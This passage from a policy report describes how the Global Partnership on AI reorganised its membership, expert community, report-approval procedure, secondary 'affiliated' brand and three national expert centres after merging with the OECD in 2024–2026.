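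The adherence requirement does not fully explain the slow growth. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all met it by December 2023 but were still not members in 2026. They may not have applied, or members may not have agreed to admit them. Croatia's Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation reported that its minister attended a meeting on joining, but Croatia is not on the 2026 list. The Council's summary and the OECD's membership pages do not explain how members judged the two successful applications. An explanation would be most useful for Saudi Arabia, given the human rights condition and long-standing criticism of the kingdom's record.

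Countries can take part in GPAI meetings without joining. Romania's economy minister spoke at a ministerial meeting in Paris at France's invitation, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. The concept note allows for such invitations, which let a government speak but not take part in decisions.

A meeting planned for late 2025 would have given ministers an earlier chance to discuss expansion. In May, Slovakia told other EU governments that it would host a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *Global Partnership on AI Summit*, 2025). The programme was to include a discussion of how to share the benefits of AI with emerging and developing countries.

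The Council meeting in Bratislava probably did not take place. Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD held an AI forum there that week, but it was about education, according to STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, listed the forum's three main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. When GPAI's Council met in February 2026, the meeting summary cited the Belgrade declaration as the guide to its work and mentioned no Bratislava declaration. No explanation for the change of plan is public.

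At that 2026 meeting, ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as evidence of growing interest in GPAI. They called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective and wanted a diversity of national and regional views. The summary sets no target, names no other candidates and does not repeat the 2024 commitment to focus on low- and middle-income countries. But ministers listed among their key projects a set of policy tools that GPAI would develop with non-member countries and regions to help economies worldwide benefit from AI.

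## Who controls the experts, the centres and the GPAI name

Members had to decide how much freedom to give GPAI's outside experts, and the national centres that supported them, inside the merged partnership. Under GPAI's concept note, governments reserved the GPAI name for work they had approved and gave experts and centres a second brand for their own projects.

### One expert community

The Multistakeholder Experts Group and ONE AI became a single expert community, which took over the two networks' ten working groups. The merger probably brought in more officials. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the GPAI group had 150 experts, of whom 56 per cent came from science, 21 per cent from industry and only 6 per cent from government institutions. ONE AI also included officials, and the secretariat wrote that government participants in the merged community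 would often be in charge of national AI strategies.

Specialists can no longer nominate themselves, as they could for the old group, which also took nominations from member countries. Under the concept note, members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to balance disciplines, sectors, regions and genders. A specialist without a government's backing therefore needs an invitation from OECD staff. Experts can stay without a time limit. The centres' own projects are more open, and in the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the centres invite new contributors to write to them directly.

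That page puts the community at more than 240 experts, while the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts it at over 500. The two figures may cover different groups.

### From outline to publication

A report that is to carry the GPAI name goes through six steps under the concept note:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the work programme.
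2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary either asks for changes or approves and "declassifies" the document, which means clearing it for public release.
6. The report appears on a GPAI webpage hosted by the OECD, with the logos of both.

Experts advise on the outline and the text, but OECD staff do the drafting and governments decide. This differs sharply from the old rules, which kept the secretariat out of the substance of the experts' work. Because the Plenary acts by consensus, a single government can hold up a report.

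The strictest procedure applies to documents, which readers are most likely to take for the members' common position. Governments kept less control over other kinds of work. The secretariat shows them its plans for a database and takes their comments before the database goes live, but it only has to inform them about a workshop.

The experts' 2023 report carried a disclaimer on its opening page that the contents were the personal opinions of the experts involved, not necessarily shared by GPAI or its members. In the introduction, the group's chair, Inma Martinez, wrote that citizens blamed governments for reacting too late to the dangers of AI, and that the experts and centres had "fought hard" to hold a workshop in Montreal. The 44 governments and the EU would probably not have agreed to publish either remark as their own.

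Before the merger, GPAI's experts were responsible for their own conclusions, but governments could influence what they studied. GPAI's council had to approve new projects, and Canada and France supplied the basic project funding. When American officials wanted a quick analysis of generative AI, Martinez changed the group's plans and called a "town hall" meeting of experts and governments in May 2023.

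The secretariat argued that the new procedure would protect the quality of the work and give members "ownership" of it. Governments are more likely to act on a report that they have helped to shape and have approved. But experts can no longer use the GPAI name for advice that some governments dislike. Their earlier proposal to require by law a detection tool for AI-generated content would now need the consent of every member, including any that oppose such a law.

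### What the centres received

Each of the three centres has a seat on the Steering Group, which takes no decisions. They are observers in the Plenary, so they can speak but cannot block anything. They may propose projects, and they may lead workshops and three planned programmes: a Lab for research, an Incubator for expanding promising projects and an Academy for training.

The centres' home governments continue to fund them directly, and the centres can seek extra money or in-kind help for particular projects. The secretariat wrote that members had no current plans for more centres. Instead, any member can designate a national AI institute to join the expert community, so other countries can take part in work that Canada and France had long dominated.

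The most important concession was a separate "affiliated" brand, which experts and centres can use for projects outside the official programme. Its logo shows a link to GPAI but looks different from the official one.

| | Official GPAI work | Affiliated work |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The work programme that the Plenary approves | Proposals from experts, with or without the centres' help |
| Governments' role | They approve and declassify reports by consensus | They have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand |
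| Name | GPAI and OECD logos | A distinct brand linked to GPAI |
| Funding | The partnership's budget and voluntary contributions | Nothing from the partnership's budget |

The three-week period applies to the proposal, and the note does not require governments to approve the finished result. It also does not specify what happens if a member objects. A centre would probably find it hard to ignore a strong objection from the government that funds it, even though a comment is not formally a veto.

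Governments gained full control over the GPAI name but accepted that related work would appear without their approval. Experts and centres kept the freedom to publish but lost the better-known name and any claim on the common budget. The result is odd because, in the old dispute over GPAI's mission, several governments had wanted it to produce practical tools and leave policy to officials. Much of the practical work now appears under the secondary brand, while the main brand covers policy reports.

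### What the June request suggests

According to the secretariat, the Executive Council wanted only the centres' role clarified when it approved the draft terms on 4 June 2024. The centres were evidently a harder subject than the merger itself, with less than four weeks left before the hosting arrangement expired.

The secretariat did not record who wanted the clarification. Canada, France and Japan had reason to seek firm guarantees for the centres they funded. Other governments may have worried that nationally funded bodies would speak in GPAI's name without permission. The final text addresses both concerns by guaranteeing the centres seats and giving their independent work a separate brand. The annex on that brand was probably a response to the June request, since it covers at length what the centres may do outside the official programme.

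In its *Activity Report*, CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, described the year to March 2024 as one of negotiations between GPAI's member countries and the OECD over the secretariat. It expected the following year to "secure this repositioning" and made diversifying its funding one of its priorities. This account supports the view that the OECD was a party to the talks, but does not indicate what the two sides disagreed about.

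### Japan's new centre

As GPAI's chair, Japan proposed the third centre at the New Delhi summit in December 2023, when members were starting to reconsider GPAI's future. According to an announcement by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the government wanted the centre to gather evidence for policy on generative AI and to support the Hiroshima AI Process. Through that process, the G7 had agreed in October 2023 on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

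The Tokyo centre opened on 1 July 2024, the day after the hosting arrangement expired, under Yuko Harayama, a professor emeritus of Tohoku University. Five days earlier, the Executive Council had approved the concept note, which gave Tokyo the same rights as Montreal and Paris. Japan had therefore secured the centre a place in the new structure before it opened.

The Tokyo centre's first main project, on the safety and assurance of generative AI (SAFE), grew out of the experts' town hall of May 2023. The experts had proposed it as the first project to span all four of GPAI's working groups. In October 2024, NICT described it as the centre's central activity.

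### The centres' work from 2024 to 2026

The three centres soon began to act as a group. A workshop in Paris in May 2024 led them to sign a memorandum of understanding, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024–25. That October they spent three days at Inria discussing their role in the merged partnership, and also met the OECD secretariat about the next year's plan.

The draft plan contained around 20 projects, including one on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that the Tokyo centre was to manage. NICT reported that members put off a decision on the plan at the first Plenary in November because some OECD countries raised concerns about the timetable and the process for adopting it. NICT did not name the countries or link their concerns to the centres. At the Council meeting in Belgrade three weeks later, the secretariat could still present only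 a preliminary outline.

The agentic AI project went ahead, but with a larger role for the OECD. By June 2025 the Tokyo centre was sharing responsibility for it with the secretariat, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). In November the centre presented its part of the project, collecting examples of practical use (NICT, *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025). The centres can thus contribute to official projects but share control of them.

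They have more freedom in the projects that the OECD and the centres now call "GPAI-associated". Many of the ideas for these projects come from an annual two-day innovation workshop, where experts and officials design projects together.

| Workshop | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 2023 | 80 according to GPAI, almost 110 according to CEIMIA | 18 |
| Paris, May 2024 | About 120 | 24 |
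| Tokyo, May 2025 | Over 170, of whom 137 attended in person | 41 |
| Brazil, May 2026 | 75 | Over 15 |

At the Tokyo workshop, one group proposed a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages, and another proposed "living labs" to share good examples of AI use, especially in poorer countries (ITU-AJ's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*). The centres reported both ideas to the Plenary the following month, and projects based on them entered the 2026 work plan. The Brazilian event was less than half the size, but it took place at the invitation of a government outside the OECD. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) described it as the event that shapes the associated work plan.

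The OECD lists nine associated projects under the 2026 work plan, even though the concept note placed affiliated projects outside the official programme. In practice, members see official and associated projects together, and the distinction matters mainly for approval, branding and money. Several of the nine are older GPAI projects that now carry the secondary brand, including a mentoring scheme for teams building responsible AI and a guide to sharing government data.

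The Montreal centre's work appears to have continued without interruption during the transition. CEIMIA counted 35 project results in the year to March 2025, out of 87 since 2021, although many of those projects had begun before the merger. For the guide to sharing government data, it ran pilots with public bodies in Nigeria, Türkiye and Uruguay. Two of these countries are outside GPAI.

By March 2025 the centre had taken part in projects worth more than 12.1 million Canadian dollars. About 4 million of this was seed funding and 8.1 million was for expanding projects. The total included about 5.7 million from the United Kingdom and 1.5 million from Singapore. These sums qualify Andrew Wyckoff's claim that governments find it nearly impossible to fund another country's centre. Governments may be willing to pay for a project they want, even if they would not cover the centre's running costs.

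The centres are independent of the partnership's budget, so they rely on national governments. CEIMIA again planned to diversify its income in 2025–26, citing a complex geopolitical situation. In May 2026 its executive director, Sophie Fallaha, said the centre intended to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy. A Canadian government with different priorities could therefore change the centre's work without any decision by GPAI.

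The centres' name also changed. NICT (2026) still called them "Expert Support Centers" in its report on the February 2026 New Delhi summit, while the co-chairs' summary of that week's Council meeting used "Centres of the GPAI Expert Community" (GPAI, 2026). The new name fits their current role better, since they now run their own projects as well as supporting other people's.

### How the centres and governments judged the change

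The centres' published accounts of the merger are favourable. CEIMIA's chair, John Hepburn, wrote that the centre had met the considerable challenge of the transition with great success. CEIMIA saw the partnership's strength as combining consensus policy work with more exploratory projects. OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop* makes the same argument in almost the same words, and adds that the exploratory work provides knowledge on which members can build a consensus.

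These accounts are weak evidence of how the experts felt. The centres write for the governments that fund them, and they came out of the negotiation with guaranteed seats and a brand they could use. Individual experts who valued publishing under the GPAI name had more to lose.

At the Council meeting in Belgrade in December 2024, the chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, called the expert community a key strength of GPAI and described the merged version as broad and inclusive. She also praised the three centres. But according to GPAI's summary record, some delegations stressed the value of strengthening its commitment to working with people outside government. At least a few members seem to have thought, five months after the merger, that the partnership needed to do more to involve such people.
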